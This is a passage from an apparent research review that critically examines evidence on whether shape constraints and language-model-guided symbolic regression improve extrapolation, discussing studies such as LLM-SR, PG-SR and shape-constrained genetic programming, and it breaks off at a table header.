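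| Has the form ax/(b + x) | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| *True value* | *0.75* | *0.909* |

The rule that the curve never falls excludes predictions below 0.667, but it allows the equation that predicts 91 million. The ceiling of 1 excludes that equation only if the checker tests past about x = 3.7, where the equation first exceeds 1. A check that stopped at x = 3 would accept it.

Concavity helps only near the data. The slope at x = 2 is 1/9, and a concave curve never gets steeper, so the value at x = 3 is at most 0.667 + 0.111 = 0.778. The tangent line at x = 2 reaches the ceiling of 1 at x = 5. Beyond that point the ceiling is the tighter limit, so concavity adds nothing at x = 10. Which constraint is worth encoding therefore depends on where predictions are needed.

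Knowing the form of the equation narrows the prediction far more than any of the shape constraints, because two exact points fix both constants. Real measurements, however, contain errors. If the reading at x = 1 is the correct 0.5 but the reading at x = 2 is 0.65 instead of 0.667, the fitted curve gives 0.855 at x = 10, so a 2.5% error in one measurement becomes a 6% error in the prediction. That is still much better than knowing only that the value lies between 0.667 and 1.

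A law of motion can likewise fit the data and be wrong elsewhere. Ahmadi and El Khadir give the example of an object that circles the origin at distance 1, where the only data come from that orbit. Under the true law, the object moves in a circle from any starting distance. They construct another law that produces the same orbit at distance 1 but adds an outward speed of r(r² − 1) at distance r. Under this second law, an object that starts at distance 1.01 escapes to infinity before it completes a third of a lap.

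Several of their constraints would exclude the false law. One requires that anything starting inside a given region stays there, which a program can test by checking that no velocity on the region's edge points outwards. At distance 2 the false law gives an outward speed of 6, so it fails for a disc of that radius, while the true law gives zero and passes. Another requires the law to conserve an energy (to be Hamiltonian). The false law fails this too, but a different wrong law passes, because conserving energy does not determine the speed here. That law keeps every object on a circle and matches the data at distance 1, but it moves an object at distance 2 four times too fast.

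### Assuming that the curve stays as it was

Even without explicit constraints, a model's form implies an assumption about unseen inputs. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) notes that collections of decision trees predict a constant value beyond the data, while other methods extrapolate linearly. For the gas curve at x = 10, constant extrapolation gives 0.667 and linear extrapolation gives 1.556.

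To avoid relying on an expert, Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function's slope stays within the range found in the data, even at inputs outside the data. This puts a lower and an upper limit on the function at every new input. The limits meet where there are data and usually spread apart farther away. The user can instead make the same assumption about the second derivative or a higher one.

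On [0, 2] the slope of the gas curve falls from 1 to 1/9. If the slope stays within that range up to x = 10, the value there is between 0.667 + 8/9 = 1.556 and 0.667 + 8 = 8.667. The true value, 0.909, is below both limits because the curve keeps flattening after x = 2. Applying the same method to the second derivative gives a value that is too low. The second derivative runs from −2 to −0.074 on [0, 2], and if it stays within that range, the curve peaks and then falls below −0.8 by x = 10.

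This doesn't refute the method, because Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the limits hold when the assumption holds, and the gas curve violates it. But a chemist who knows that the surface fills up would have rejected both versions, while the measurements on [0, 2] give no reason to reject either.

Their way of reporting results also suits expert-written constraints. They give a range and show that its midpoint is the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error. They also divide the width of the range by the size of the measurement noise. With the rules "never falls" and "never exceeds 1", the midpoint at x = 10 is 0.833 and the width is 0.333. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio is 6.7, so ignorance about the curve matters far more than noise. A search that returns a single feasible equation doesn't show that another one, with an equally good fit, could differ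 from it by 0.3 there.

### Wrong rules that fit all the data

If the scientist believes that the surface can hold at most 0.8 units, the rule agrees with every measurement, since none exceeds 0.667. But the true curve passes 0.8 at x = 4, and beyond that point all feasible candidates are wrong. At x = 10, the closest they can get to the true value of 0.909 is 0.8. No amount of new test data from [0, 2] would reveal the mistake.

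Making the rule soft offers little protection. Data can override a soft constraint, but there are no data at x = 10. The true equation would be penalised for its behaviour there, so an equation that fits [0, 2] nearly as well and levels off below 0.8 would score better.

A ceiling of 0.6 would be easier to catch, because the measurements cross it at x = 1.5 and every feasible candidate would fit badly from there on. Comparing the training error with and without a constraint can therefore reveal rules that are wrong inside the training range, but not rules that are wrong only outside it. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that a physics model can pass every available test of fit and still describe the wrong mechanism.

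Such a rule makes it impossible to recover the true law, but it can still improve predictions by excluding much larger errors than the one it causes. Together with the rule "never falls", the wrong ceiling keeps every candidate between 0.667 and 0.8 at x = 10, so none is off by more than 0.25. Continuing the curve in a straight line gives an error of 0.65.

### What a fair test needs

Mathematics cannot show that a particular set of rules improves OOD predictions, so this has to be tested experimentally. The basic test is to run the same search with and without the constraints. Comparing PG-SR with LLM-SR does not isolate the effect of the constraints, because PG-SR also adds a warm-up, a repair step, refinement and stored lessons. The two runs also need the same budget, which can be measured in candidates or in computing time. Kronberger and colleagues found that checking constraints made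 tree-based genetic programming about five times slower, so a constrained search given the same number of candidates uses far more computing time, and one given the same time tests fewer candidates. A careful study would report results for both equal candidates and equal time.

A further run could apply the same rules only within the training range. If it performs as well on new conditions as the fully constrained search, the rules probably helped the search find good equations but provided little information about the unseen region.

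Chance also affects the results, because these searches are random. If a method finds an excellent equation in one run out of five on average, the best of five runs will be excellent 67% of the time, but a user who runs it once will usually get a worse one. Xiao and colleagues report the best of several runs for every method, which favours methods whose results vary a lot. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used a stricter protocol in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared nine ways of training image classifiers for unfamiliar conditions and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices for the settings, starting weights and data splits, which required training 45,900 networks.

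In the study's tests, ordinary training on the pooled data matched or beat the special methods. It also beat published results, but that comparison is weaker because the study used larger networks than earlier work on most of the data sets. This difference shows why methods should be compared under equal budgets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also insist that researchers specify how they select the final model, and that they select it without using the test conditions. For equation discovery, this covers choosing an equation from the Pareto front, choosing among repeated runs and setting penalty factors. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the gains that special methods had shown on one benchmark of coloured digits vanished once researchers stopped using the test conditions for selection.

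Constraints can leak the test answers. An expert who had seen the measurement at x = 10 could write a floor of 0.90 and a ceiling of 0.91 there, and any search that obeyed them would appear to extrapolate well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz address a similar problem in a test on rotated digits. They forbid training on artificially rotated images because the test's designers know that only rotation changes. They allow prior knowledge on photographs, where the differences arose naturally. Simulated systems resemble the rotated digits because whoever wrote the simulation knows the law. It is safest to write the rules, their regions and their tolerances before the test conditions are chosen, or at least without seeing them.

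### Better accuracy or better robustness

A fair test also has to report both ID and OOD errors. The figures below are invented.

| Search | ID NMSE | OOD NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, short run | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Unconstrained, long run | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Constrained, outcome 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Constrained, outcome 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

In both outcomes the OOD error is ten times lower than in the short unconstrained run, so OOD error alone cannot distinguish them. In outcome 1 the ID error has also fallen tenfold, and a longer unconstrained search gives the same result. The constraint has made the model more accurate everywhere, which is useful, especially if it saves computing time, but it has not made the model more robust to the change of conditions. In outcome 2 the ID error is no lower than in the short run, so the improvement must come from how the equation behaves outside the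 ID data.

Researchers who study image classifiers call this second kind of gain effective robustness. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) defines it as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy, using a line fitted to many ordinary models. For equations, the equivalent would be a line fitted to the log ID and log OOD errors of many unconstrained runs. Dividing one error by the other is not enough, because the two NMSE values have different denominators and the errors may not fall in proportion.

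Such a line does not always exist. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) finds that ID and OOD accuracy rise together under many changes of conditions, but also gives examples where they don't. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant inputs can reverse the relationship, so that the models with the best ID accuracy have the worst OOD accuracy. Both papers concern classifiers, but equation searches on noisy data might well show the same reversal, since a longer equation can lower its ID error by fitting quirks of the training range.

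Robustness to new conditions isn't useful on its own either, because a model that has learned nothing can have it too. On the *E. coli* data, the genetic programming package gplearn had an NMSE of 1.07 in-distribution and 1.03 out-of-distribution. Always predicting the mean of the evaluated data would give an NMSE of 1.

### Known laws and new science

Scientific laws have often worked far beyond the conditions in which people found them, which is the broader case for using them as constraints. Gomes (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of Newton's laws, which rest on observations made on Earth and also describe the planets. Gomes argues that good experimental data are often too scarce to replace such knowledge. A neural network from Gomes's group that incorporated thermodynamic rules and the law of X-ray diffraction worked out the crystal structures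 in a bismuth–copper–vanadium oxide system, which human experts had been unable to solve. This led to a mixture of three materials that responded to light better than the established single material, although scientists had assumed that mixing would make such materials worse.

The rules in that network came from well-tested physics. The belief about mixtures was also domain knowledge, but a team that had written it as a constraint on which materials to consider would have missed the discovery.

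Gomes also mentions that Einstein had to modify Newton's laws for speeds near that of light, which is evidence against relying on fixed rules. In Newtonian mechanics, speeds add. For two speeds of 300 metres per second, that rule is wrong by about one part in a trillion, so a checker that enforced it would accept every everyday measurement. For two speeds of half the speed of light, the rule gives the full speed of light, but the correct answer is 80% of it. Like the ceiling of 0.8, the rule fits the familiar range but would cause a checker to reject correct answers outside it.

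*Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) states the objection in general terms, using Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring a space of ideas and changing the rules that define it. A search within fixed constraints can only explore. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) takes the opposite approach, trying to learn physical concepts with as few assumptions as possible. The paper acknowledges a drawback of this approach, which is that its performance is not yet comparable to that of methods adapted to particular systems.

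Where measurements exist, researchers can enforce a constraint and still discover that it is wrong. In 1998, two teams trying to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up. "Expansion slows down" is a shape constraint that requires a negative second derivative. A search that enforced it could not have returned the right answer, but an unconstrained search on the same data would have fitted better, and the difference would have been a reason to re-examine the constraint.

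A better fit without the constraint is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the constraint wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall that in 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to have detected neutrinos travelling faster than light. The cause turned out to be faulty timing equipment. Enforcing the light-speed limit would have kept a program from fitting this error.

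## Evidence from symbolic regression with shape constraints

The effect of shape constraints is fairly easy to isolate, because a researcher can run the same search with and without them. Several groups have done this since 2021, mostly on problems where they knew the true formula. Adding the constraints usually made the equations satisfy them more often, which is expected because the search was designed to favour such equations. Only one group also compared errors outside the training range with and without constraints.

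### A broad test inside the training range

Kronberger and colleagues used 19 problems generated from known formulas, each with and without noise, and four real data sets, for a total of 42 problems. They derived the rules for the generated problems from the formulas, and specialists set the rules for the real data. Each algorithm ran 30 times on each problem.

Unconstrained searches rarely found an equation that satisfied all the shape constraints, even when the data contained no noise. Constrained searches usually did, but most of their equations predicted less accurately than those found without constraints. Ordinary genetic programming had lower test error without constraints on 27 of the 42 problems, and on 32 when it also fitted the constants numerically. The interaction-transformation algorithm had lower test error without constraints on 19. Shape-constrained polynomials had the lowest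 test errors of all, but they were much larger than the equations the searches found.

The paper's subtitle is *Improving Extrapolation with Prior Knowledge*, but all of these test points came from the same region as the training data. The supplement adds training errors but no errors outside that region. The evidence on extrapolation consists of plots for the friction data, in which the constrained equations give more plausible curves at the edges. The plots don't show whether those curves are close to the real friction.

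Later papers describe shape constraints more favourably. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) says that they improve the generalisation of genetic programming but are limited on highly non-linear data. The 2021 test errors mostly indicate that the constraints made genetic programming generalise worse.

### Errors at the edge of the range

Haider and colleagues, including Kronberger, then tested extrapolation directly, using 13 physics formulas and three functions chosen for the purpose. For most problems they kept the outer 10% at each end of every input's range for testing, and for the Pagie function they kept the outer 30%. They derived the constraints from the true formulas and enforced them over the whole range, including the test region, which should have favoured the constrained searches. At the highest noise level, the noise in the training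 data varied as much as the signal.

A separate experiment on the 13 physics formulas measured in-distribution error. Haider and colleagues took the best constrained and the best unconstrained result on each problem and counted how often the constrained one had a lower, equal or higher error:

| Noise | ID, 13 problems (lower / equal / higher) | OOD, 16 problems (lower / equal / higher) |
|---|---|---|
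| None | 2 / 6 / 5 | 0 / 4 / 12 |
| 10% | 12 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 0 / 9 |
| 30% | 9 / 0 / 4 | 5 / 1 / 10 |
| 100% | 10 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 0 / 6 |

(The errors they print give 6 / 1 / 9 for the OOD test at 30% noise.)

They had expected constraints to help most outside the training range, but the counts show the opposite. In their conclusion, they report no convincing evidence that constraints are more helpful for extrapolation in general, although their abstract says constraints improve extrapolation. The abstract of the journal version, *Shape-constrained multi-objective genetic programming for symbolic regression* (2023), mentions the extrapolation test but omits that claim.

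Even these counts flatter the constraints, because five constrained methods competed against three unconstrained ones. One of the five, the multi-objective algorithm NSGA-II, had no unconstrained counterpart. Six of the 12 in-distribution wins at 10% noise came from NSGA-II alone. It is fairer to pair each of the other methods with its own constrained version. The median OOD errors then give these counts for the 16 problems, again as lower / equal / higher with constraints:

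| Noise | Genetic programming | Genetic programming with constant fitting | Polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 3 / 12 | 0 / 3 / 13 | 8 / 5 / 3 |
| 10% | 6 / 0 / 10 | 9 / 1 / 6 | 12 / 1 / 3 |
| 30% | 7 / 0 / 9 | 9 / 0 / 7 | 12 / 1 / 3 |
| 100% | 9 / 0 / 7 | 9 / 0 / 7 | 9 / 3 / 4 |

Constraints clearly hurt genetic programming on noiseless data and made little difference on balance on noisy data. They improved polynomial models at every noise level. At 10% noise, constraints lowered the polynomials' error on 10 of the 13 physics formulas out-of-distribution but on only 6 in-distribution, as one would expect if the constraints supplied information about the unseen region. However, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution experiments used different training data, so the two errors cannot be compared for a single fitted model.

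The difference between polynomials and genetic programming probably comes from how each method searches. A solver can find the best constrained polynomial of a given degree directly, so a rule can't trap the search in a poor solution. In genetic programming, a rule excludes bad equations but also makes good ones harder to reach, and here the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled. Even with constraints, the polynomials had a higher OOD error at 10% noise than unconstrained genetic programming on 13 of the 16 problems.

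The gain is not guaranteed for polynomials either. *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing* (2026) proves that restricting a polynomial fit to monotonic curves tightens an upper bound on its extrapolation error, but notes that the actual error on a given data set may not fall.

### Three functions, one success

The clearest success was the Pagie function,

1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴)

Constraints cut the OOD NMSE of genetic programming from 0.47 to 0.04 without noise and from 3.8 to 0.09 at 30% noise. The constraints are unusually informative here. They require the function to rise as either input moves away from zero and never to exceed 2. The training data stop at x = 2 and y = 2, where the function has already reached 1.88, so the true value must lie between 1.88 and 2 whenever both inputs are above 2. On noiseless data, the version with constant fitting found the exact law in every run without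 constraints, and adding them raised its error from 0 to 0.01.

The other two functions, Kotanchek and UnwrappedBall, each have a single hump. On Kotanchek at 10% noise, unconstrained genetic programming had an error of 0.39, or 0.15 with constant fitting. All four constrained evolutionary algorithms had a median error of 2.6525. Four different algorithms would be unlikely to match to four decimal places unless they had returned the same prediction, most likely a constant. A constant equal to the average of the training data satisfies the constraints but is far too high at the foot of the hump, where the test points are. The constrained polynomial had an error of 0.14, so the constraints allowed a good solution, but the evolutionary searches didn't find one.

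On UnwrappedBall, which has five inputs, every constrained method did badly. At 10% noise, the constrained evolutionary algorithms had errors between 8.2 and 9.2, compared with 0.78 for unconstrained genetic programming with constant fitting. Constraints also raised the polynomials' error from 1.1 to 5.6.

### Keeping violators and changing the check

Later experiments are relevant to two of the three causes that Kronberger and colleagues suggested for the worse errors: lost diversity and wrong rejections by interval arithmetic.

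NSGA-II keeps constraint-violating models in the population, which should preserve diversity. On noiseless data, it had a lower in-distribution error on 10 of the 13 formulas than genetic programming that rejects these models, and never a higher one. Out of distribution, NSGA-II was better on six of the 16 problems and worse on six. Keeping constraint-violating models therefore seems to have improved the fit but not extrapolation, although NSGA-II also differs from ordinary genetic programming in other ways.

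The stricter check probably matters for extrapolation, since Haider and colleagues found in 2022 that sampling worked better than interval arithmetic on points outside the training range. *A conic optimization framework for shape-constrained functional regression analysis* (2026) provides similar evidence for a different kind of model. It compares ways of estimating curves that link measurements over time. An earlier method enforces the shape through conditions that are stricter than necessary, and its bias did not shrink as the amount of data grew. The paper suggests that these conditions may exclude good approximations. Its own method satisfied every constraint and had a lower estimation error than the unconstrained version, which violated the true shape in nearly every simulation. These were errors in the estimated curves, not in predictions for new conditions.

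*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* also tested its equations on the top and bottom tenths of the range. Median errors with NSGA-III ranged from 0.06 to 0.89 and were slightly but not significantly lower than with NSGA-II. The study did not include an unconstrained search for comparison, so its errors cannot be used to measure the effect of the constraints.

Searches can still settle on a solution too early. In *Comparing Constraint Evaluation Methods for Shape-Constrained Regression*, Haider, Bachinger and colleagues (2025) raise the penalty during the run and try several ways of keeping the population diverse.

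### Rules checked by a solver

Błądek and Krawiec used a solver to look for counterexamples. They split the 500 examples for each known formula at random into training, validation and test sets, so they measured only in-distribution error.

They found a trade-off similar to the one in the 2021 study. The variant that obeyed the most rules scored candidates directly on each rule and gave those scores extra weight. Its test error was significantly higher than that of a variant that used only the counterexamples. It was also higher than that of ordinary genetic programming, which used the same selection method but ignored the rules.

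The most accurate of the counterexample variants had the best average rank on test error in a comparison with standard machine-learning methods. Błądek and Krawiec suggest that the constraints reduce overfitting by shrinking the search space, but the advantage may also come from using formulas instead of trees or kernels. Random forests, which average many decision trees, satisfied a larger share of the constraints on average than the best constrained search, mainly because they did well on symmetry and limits. The constrained searches did better on monotonicity and fixed values.

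The one real case was predicting the performance of 209 computer processors from six specifications, under three rules: performance is never negative, and it doesn't fall when the machine cycle gets shorter or when the cache gets larger. Gradient boosting had a mean squared error of 96 on the training data and about 2,300 on the test data, a sign of heavy overfitting. The constrained searches still did no better, with test errors from about 2,800 to 5,600.

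Błądek and Krawiec then replaced the length of the machine cycle with its reciprocal, the clock frequency. The errors of the standard methods ranged from 2,400 to 18,000, and those of the constrained searches from 3,100 to 5,400. Błądek and Krawiec take these results as evidence that their method generalises better. But the best standard method still had the lowest error, and the data covered the same processors, described differently.

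### Finding the right law

*Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* applied three thermodynamic rules to four historical data sets of gas adsorption. It used all the data for fitting and tested whether the search found the accepted formula, so it offers only indirect evidence about extrapolation.

Rejecting every equation that broke a rule stalled the search in both programs the study tested, apparently because this removed intermediate equations that lead to better ones. The study therefore raised the error PySR assigned to an equation by 30% for each rule the equation broke. In the second program, which searches by Bayesian sampling, it gave rule-breaking equations a lower prior probability.

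For nitrogen on mica, PySR found the Langmuir formula only when the penalties were on, while the Bayesian program found it either way. With them on, the share of equations that predicted no gas on the surface at zero pressure rose from 2.2% to about 10% in PySR and from 37% to 72% in the Bayesian program.

The penalties could be too weak to matter. For methane, PySR preferred an equation with an extra constant that broke the rules, because it fitted better than the Langmuir formula even after the penalty. For isobutane, where the accepted formula is about twice as long, PySR settled with or without penalties on

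(c₁p + c₂) / (c₃ + p)

where p is the pressure. This fits the data well, but at zero pressure it predicts c₂/c₃ units of gas on the surface when there should be none. Penalties even made PySR's equations break the other two rules more often. The Bayesian program found the accepted form with the rules switched on, but with such poorly fitted constants that its error was about ten times too high.

Neither program recovered the BET formula for the fourth data set. Both found other equations that fitted about as well or better, but none of these had the BET formula's steep rise near the pressure at which the gas becomes a liquid.

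Both versions of PySR ran for the same number of iterations, so the constrained one, which was ten times slower, used far more computing time. An unconstrained search might also have found the Langmuir formula with the extra time.

Martinek, Reuter and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Shape Constraints in Symbolic Regression using Penalized Least Squares* by limiting every run to ten minutes. They searched for three known formulas in three ways: without constraints, with constraint violations minimised as an extra objective, and with the constraints also applied while fitting the constants. Constraints helped most when data were scarce. Applying them during both fitting and selection recovered the formula significantly more often in some tests than applying them only during selection, and was never significantly worse.

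They confirmed each success on a wider range than the training data covered. For the bell curve, the training data ran from −5 to 5 and the check from −10 to 10. But the program first refitted the constants to the wider data, so a success shows that the search found the right form, not that the original constants would have extrapolated well. With little training data, those constants could be quite inaccurate.

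### Filling a gap between measurements

The clearest gain in robustness comes from the method in *Functional BART with Shape Priors* (2025), which predicts whole curves by adding up many small decision trees instead of fitting an equation. The method can be run with or without shape constraints. When training and test points came from the same distribution, the constraints brought no consistent benefit. In another test, the training points came only from the first and last quarters of the range, while the test points covered all of it. The two versions did about equally well in the outer quarters, but the constrained one was much more accurate in the middle, where there was no training data.

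This is the pattern expected when a constraint improves robustness and not just general accuracy. The paper calls the middle region extrapolation, but there are data on both sides of it, which makes a shape constraint much stronger. If a curve never falls, its values inside the gap must lie between its values at the two edges. Beyond the last measurement, the same constraint sets only a lower limit.

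## Evidence from searches guided by language models

A language model brings domain knowledge to a search even without written constraints, so if PG-SR predicts better than PySR, the constraints may explain only part of the improvement. Comparisons that keep the language model and change only the constraints are more informative, but few exist.

### How the benchmarks create new conditions

In the LLM-SR experiments, Shojaee and colleagues withheld times 0 to 20 for both oscillators and the 200°C data for aluminium. A rough calculation from the published equation for Oscillator 2 gives swings of about 0.55 at the start and below 0.25 by time 20, so the test includes positions that the training data lack. For *E. coli*, the paper shades the training region in a plot but does not state its limits.

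Shojaee and colleagues later built LLM-SRBench, which has 239 problems. Of these, 111 are rearranged physics formulas, such as an energy formula solved for the mass, and have no OOD data. The other 128 combine textbook terms with terms that the language model GPT-4o invented, such as sin(√A) in the rate of a reaction with concentration A. Each of these 128 problems has 5,000 evenly spaced points, and the last 500 form the OOD set. For reactions, populations and oscillators, the points run from time 0 to 60, so the OOD set starts at about time 54. For materials, the points are ordered by temperature, and the last 500 are presumably the hottest, which would make the OOD set a true extrapolation.

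Data from later times do not always contain new states. In PG-SR's chemical reaction, a small departure from equilibrium halves about every 1.3 time units. Unless the reaction starts with almost no A, it is close to equilibrium long before time 54. An equation with the correct equilibrium then predicts the later rates well, whatever its form away from equilibrium.

The invented terms are meant to stop a model from reciting a known answer, a risk that the review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also raises. When Shojaee and colleagues asked the models for equations without showing them any data, the models got at most 7% of the rearranged formulas right, compared with 31.5% for the best search. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

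### LLM-SR without written rules

The original LLM-SR paper (2024) and the PG-SR paper (2026) both compare LLM-SR with PySR on the same four problems. Xiao and colleagues reran both programs for the PG-SR paper. The table gives the OOD errors (NMSE) from both papers. LLM-SR used GPT-3.5 in the 2024 runs and Llama-3.3-70B in the 2026 runs.

| Problem | PySR, 2024 | LLM-SR, 2024 | PySR, 2026 | LLM-SR, 2026 |
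|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 1.01 | 0.026 | 0.71 | 0.022 |
| Aluminium | 0.13 | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| Oscillator 1 | 0.31 | 0.0005 | 0.000026 | 0.011 |
| Oscillator 2 | 0.0098 | 0.000038 | 0.0000021 | 0.000016 |

The 2024 results suggest that the language model's knowledge greatly improves extrapolation, but in 2026 PySR did better on both oscillators. Its error on Oscillator 1 was about 12,000 times lower than in the earlier paper, on what appears to be the same system and time window. The two teams used different PySR settings, and neither paper shows which setting matters. A constrained search can therefore look far better than PySR simply because PySR was badly configured.

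Removing the problem description from LLM-SR's prompt is a cleaner test, because the rest of the search stays the same. On Oscillator 2, the description lowered both ID and OOD error about 200-fold. On Oscillator 1, it lowered ID error about 200-fold but OOD error only about sixfold. On the aluminium data, it lowered error more at the withheld temperature than at the familiar ones. Knowing what the variables mean clearly helped the search, but only the aluminium result suggests that it helps especially under new conditions.

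*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence of such a benefit. It compares LLM-SR with Ensemble-SINDy on 109 of the benchmark's synthetic problems. SINDy builds an equation as a weighted sum of terms from a fixed list and drops the unimportant ones; the ensemble version fits many such sums. Ensemble-SINDy's median ID error was 0.00000032, 13 times lower than LLM-SR's, but its median OOD error was 0.063, 29 times higher. The equation forms that a language model proposes seem to generalise better out of distribution than sums of generic terms, at least on problems that a language model helped to write.

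A search can reach a low OOD error without finding the true law. The restoring force in Oscillator 2 is −5x·exp(0.5x), but LLM-SR returned 5(1 − exp(x)). The two differ by about 1% at x = 0.55 and 18% at x = 2, and at x = 5 the returned force is 2.4 times the true one. Both always push towards the centre, and harder on the positive side, so PG-SR's rules about the restoring force could not distinguish them either.

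### PG-SR against other searches

Xiao and colleagues report that PG-SR had the lowest ID and OOD errors on all five of their problems. The table shows two of these, *E. coli* and aluminium, and the methods that use a language model all use GPT-4o-mini there. LaSR adds a language model to PySR and has it summarise what good equations have in common. DrSR has a language model reason about the data and about earlier attempts.

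| Search | *E. coli* ID | *E. coli* OOD | Aluminium ID | Aluminium OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.151 | 0.710 | 0.0187 | 0.0772 |
| LaSR | 0.0085 | 0.100 | 0.0204 | 0.0877 |
| DrSR | 0.0949 | 0.223 | 0.0242 | 0.141 |
| LLM-SR | 0.0093 | 0.0122 | 0.0210 | 0.0860 |
| PG-SR | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0149 | 0.0463 |

PG-SR's error on *E. coli* was 7 times lower than LLM-SR's in-distribution and 8 times lower out-of-distribution, so almost all of the gain was in general accuracy. On aluminium, its error was 1.4 times lower in-distribution and 1.9 times lower out-of-distribution, which may include a small gain in robustness. With Llama-3.3-70B, the out-of-distribution gain was instead clearly larger than the in-distribution gain on *E. coli* (6.5 times against 4), but not on aluminium (2.1 against 2.3).

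The choice of language model mattered about as much as the choice of method. On aluminium, switching PG-SR from GPT-4o-mini to Llama cut its in-distribution error from 0.0149 to 0.0061, a larger reduction than switching from LLM-SR to PG-SR gave with GPT-4o-mini.

All these figures come from the best of several runs. Xiao and colleagues do not say how many runs each method had, or whether they chose the best run by ID or OOD error.

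### The same rules in other programs

The cleanest comparison in the paper adds PG-SR's constraint checker and annealed scoring to PySR and LLM-SR without changing their search procedures. In PySR, the rules enter through a custom loss function. Both programs had lower OOD errors with the rules, though neither matched PG-SR. This is evidence that the rules help, but the comparison covers only OOD errors, so it can't show whether the equations became more robust or simply more accurate everywhere.

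Xiao and colleagues also varied the rules in PG-SR on the *E. coli* data. The full set gave the lowest error. A weak set, with only the rule that growth peaks at 37°C and pH 7, reduced the error compared with using no rules, but by less than the full set did. A wrong set, with peaks at 15°C and pH 4, did about as well as no rules.

They credit the last result to annealing, which lets the data keep some influence for much of the search. But the training data also easily contradicted the wrong peaks, since they show growth peaking at 37°C and pH 7, according to the printed conversation between the expert and the language model. A rule that is false only outside the training range, like the ceiling of 0.8 on the gas curve, would be a harder test. The same conversation suggests that the weak rules added little that the search could not have learned from the data.

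When noise was added to Oscillator 1, PG-SR's OOD error rose slightly and the other programs' errors rose much more. Shojaee and colleagues had earlier found a similar result on Oscillator 2, where LLM-SR, which has no checker, withstood moderate noise better than PySR. Some of PG-SR's resistance to noise may therefore come from the language model.

PG-SR's error also rose slightly when Xiao and colleagues halved the training data, then hardly changed as they cut the data to 5%. They conclude that the rules become the main guide when data are scarce. A simpler possible explanation is that 5% of the data is still enough. A typical LLM-SRBench problem has 4,000 training points, so 5% is 200, which is plenty for fitting ten constants if the noise is low.

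### Passing the checks and still failing

The most revealing result is an ablation on *E. coli*. The last row, for LLM-SR, comes from the main comparison.

| Search | ID NMSE | OOD NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PG-SR | 0.00132 | 0.00159 |
| Without warm-up | 0.00570 | 0.0509 |
| Rejecting violators instead of annealing | 0.00128 | 0.298 |
| Without refinement | 0.0875 | 0.191 |
| LLM-SR | 0.00934 | 0.0122 |

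When the program rejected every equation that failed a check, the in-distribution (ID) error was almost the same as the complete version's, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) error was 187 times as high. The resulting equation passed every check, so passing the checks was not enough for good extrapolation.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to rejection, which they say reduces diversity and hinders the search in its early stages. But a hindered search should also fit the training data worse, and this one fitted them slightly better. It seems more likely that the data and the rules allowed several very different equations, and the search happened to return a bad one. That could easily happen if PG-SR runs its checker only on training inputs.

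The best equations from a single LLM-SR run often disagree in their predictions. Cham and colleagues kept the 24 best equations from each run and put error intervals around the predictions, sized to contain 90% of the true values. Outside the training range, intervals of constant width came close to that target on 58 of the 109 problems, while intervals that widened where the 24 equations disagreed came close on 94.

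LLM-SR, in the last row of the table, has no warm-up, checker or refinement stage, but it extrapolated better than every version of PG-SR with one component removed. If each component helped on its own, the reduced versions should have fallen between LLM-SR and the complete system. Either the components work only in combination, or results vary so much from run to run that one figure per version is weak evidence. The version without refinement is roughly LLM-SR plus a warm-up and the rules, yet its in-distribution error was nine times LLM-SR's. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the rules improve LLM-SR, unless *E. coli* is an exception.

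Refinement, which requires no domain constraint, made the largest difference to the fit.

### Do the rules describe the test?

A constraint can help on new conditions only if it restricts the model's predictions there, and several of PG-SR's rules do. For Oscillator 1, one rule is that acceleration must not depend on time. The training data cover times 20 to 50 and the test data cover 0 to 20, so an equation with a small spurious time term could fit the training data and fail badly on the test data. The rule removes that risk. It is reasonable for an oscillator with no outside driving force, but removing time from the inputs would do the same for any program. A fair comparison would give every program that advantage.

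The aluminium rule, that stress falls as the metal gets hotter, also suits its test. If the rule holds at every strain, the test curve at 200°C must lie between the curves at the nearest colder and hotter temperatures. PG-SR enforces a weaker version because it checks only the overall trend. For the reaction, Xiao and colleagues do not say how they chose the OOD data. If they kept the benchmark's split, the rule that the rate is zero at equilibrium describes almost all the test data.

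The *E. coli* rules on lethal heat and acidity matter only if the test includes such conditions. The single-peak rule applies to a wider range of conditions, but it allows peaks of very different widths.

Xiao and colleagues state that their biological rules come from established principles rather than from the true equations. They do not report writing the rules before looking at the test conditions, so knowing the answers could have influenced which rules they kept.

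### SYMLANG at three times the training range

Baig and Gillani ran a larger test of SYMLANG, the system whose grammar enforces units and symmetries, on 133 simulated systems with 10% noise. For the OOD test, they drew starting states and system parameters from three times the training range, a more demanding change than a new time window. Changing a parameter such as spring stiffness makes sense only if the equation takes it as an input or the program refits it, and they do not say which they did. Their error measure is the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the signal, so their figures are not directly comparable with NMSE.

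| Method | ID error | OOD error | OOD / ID | Exact law found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
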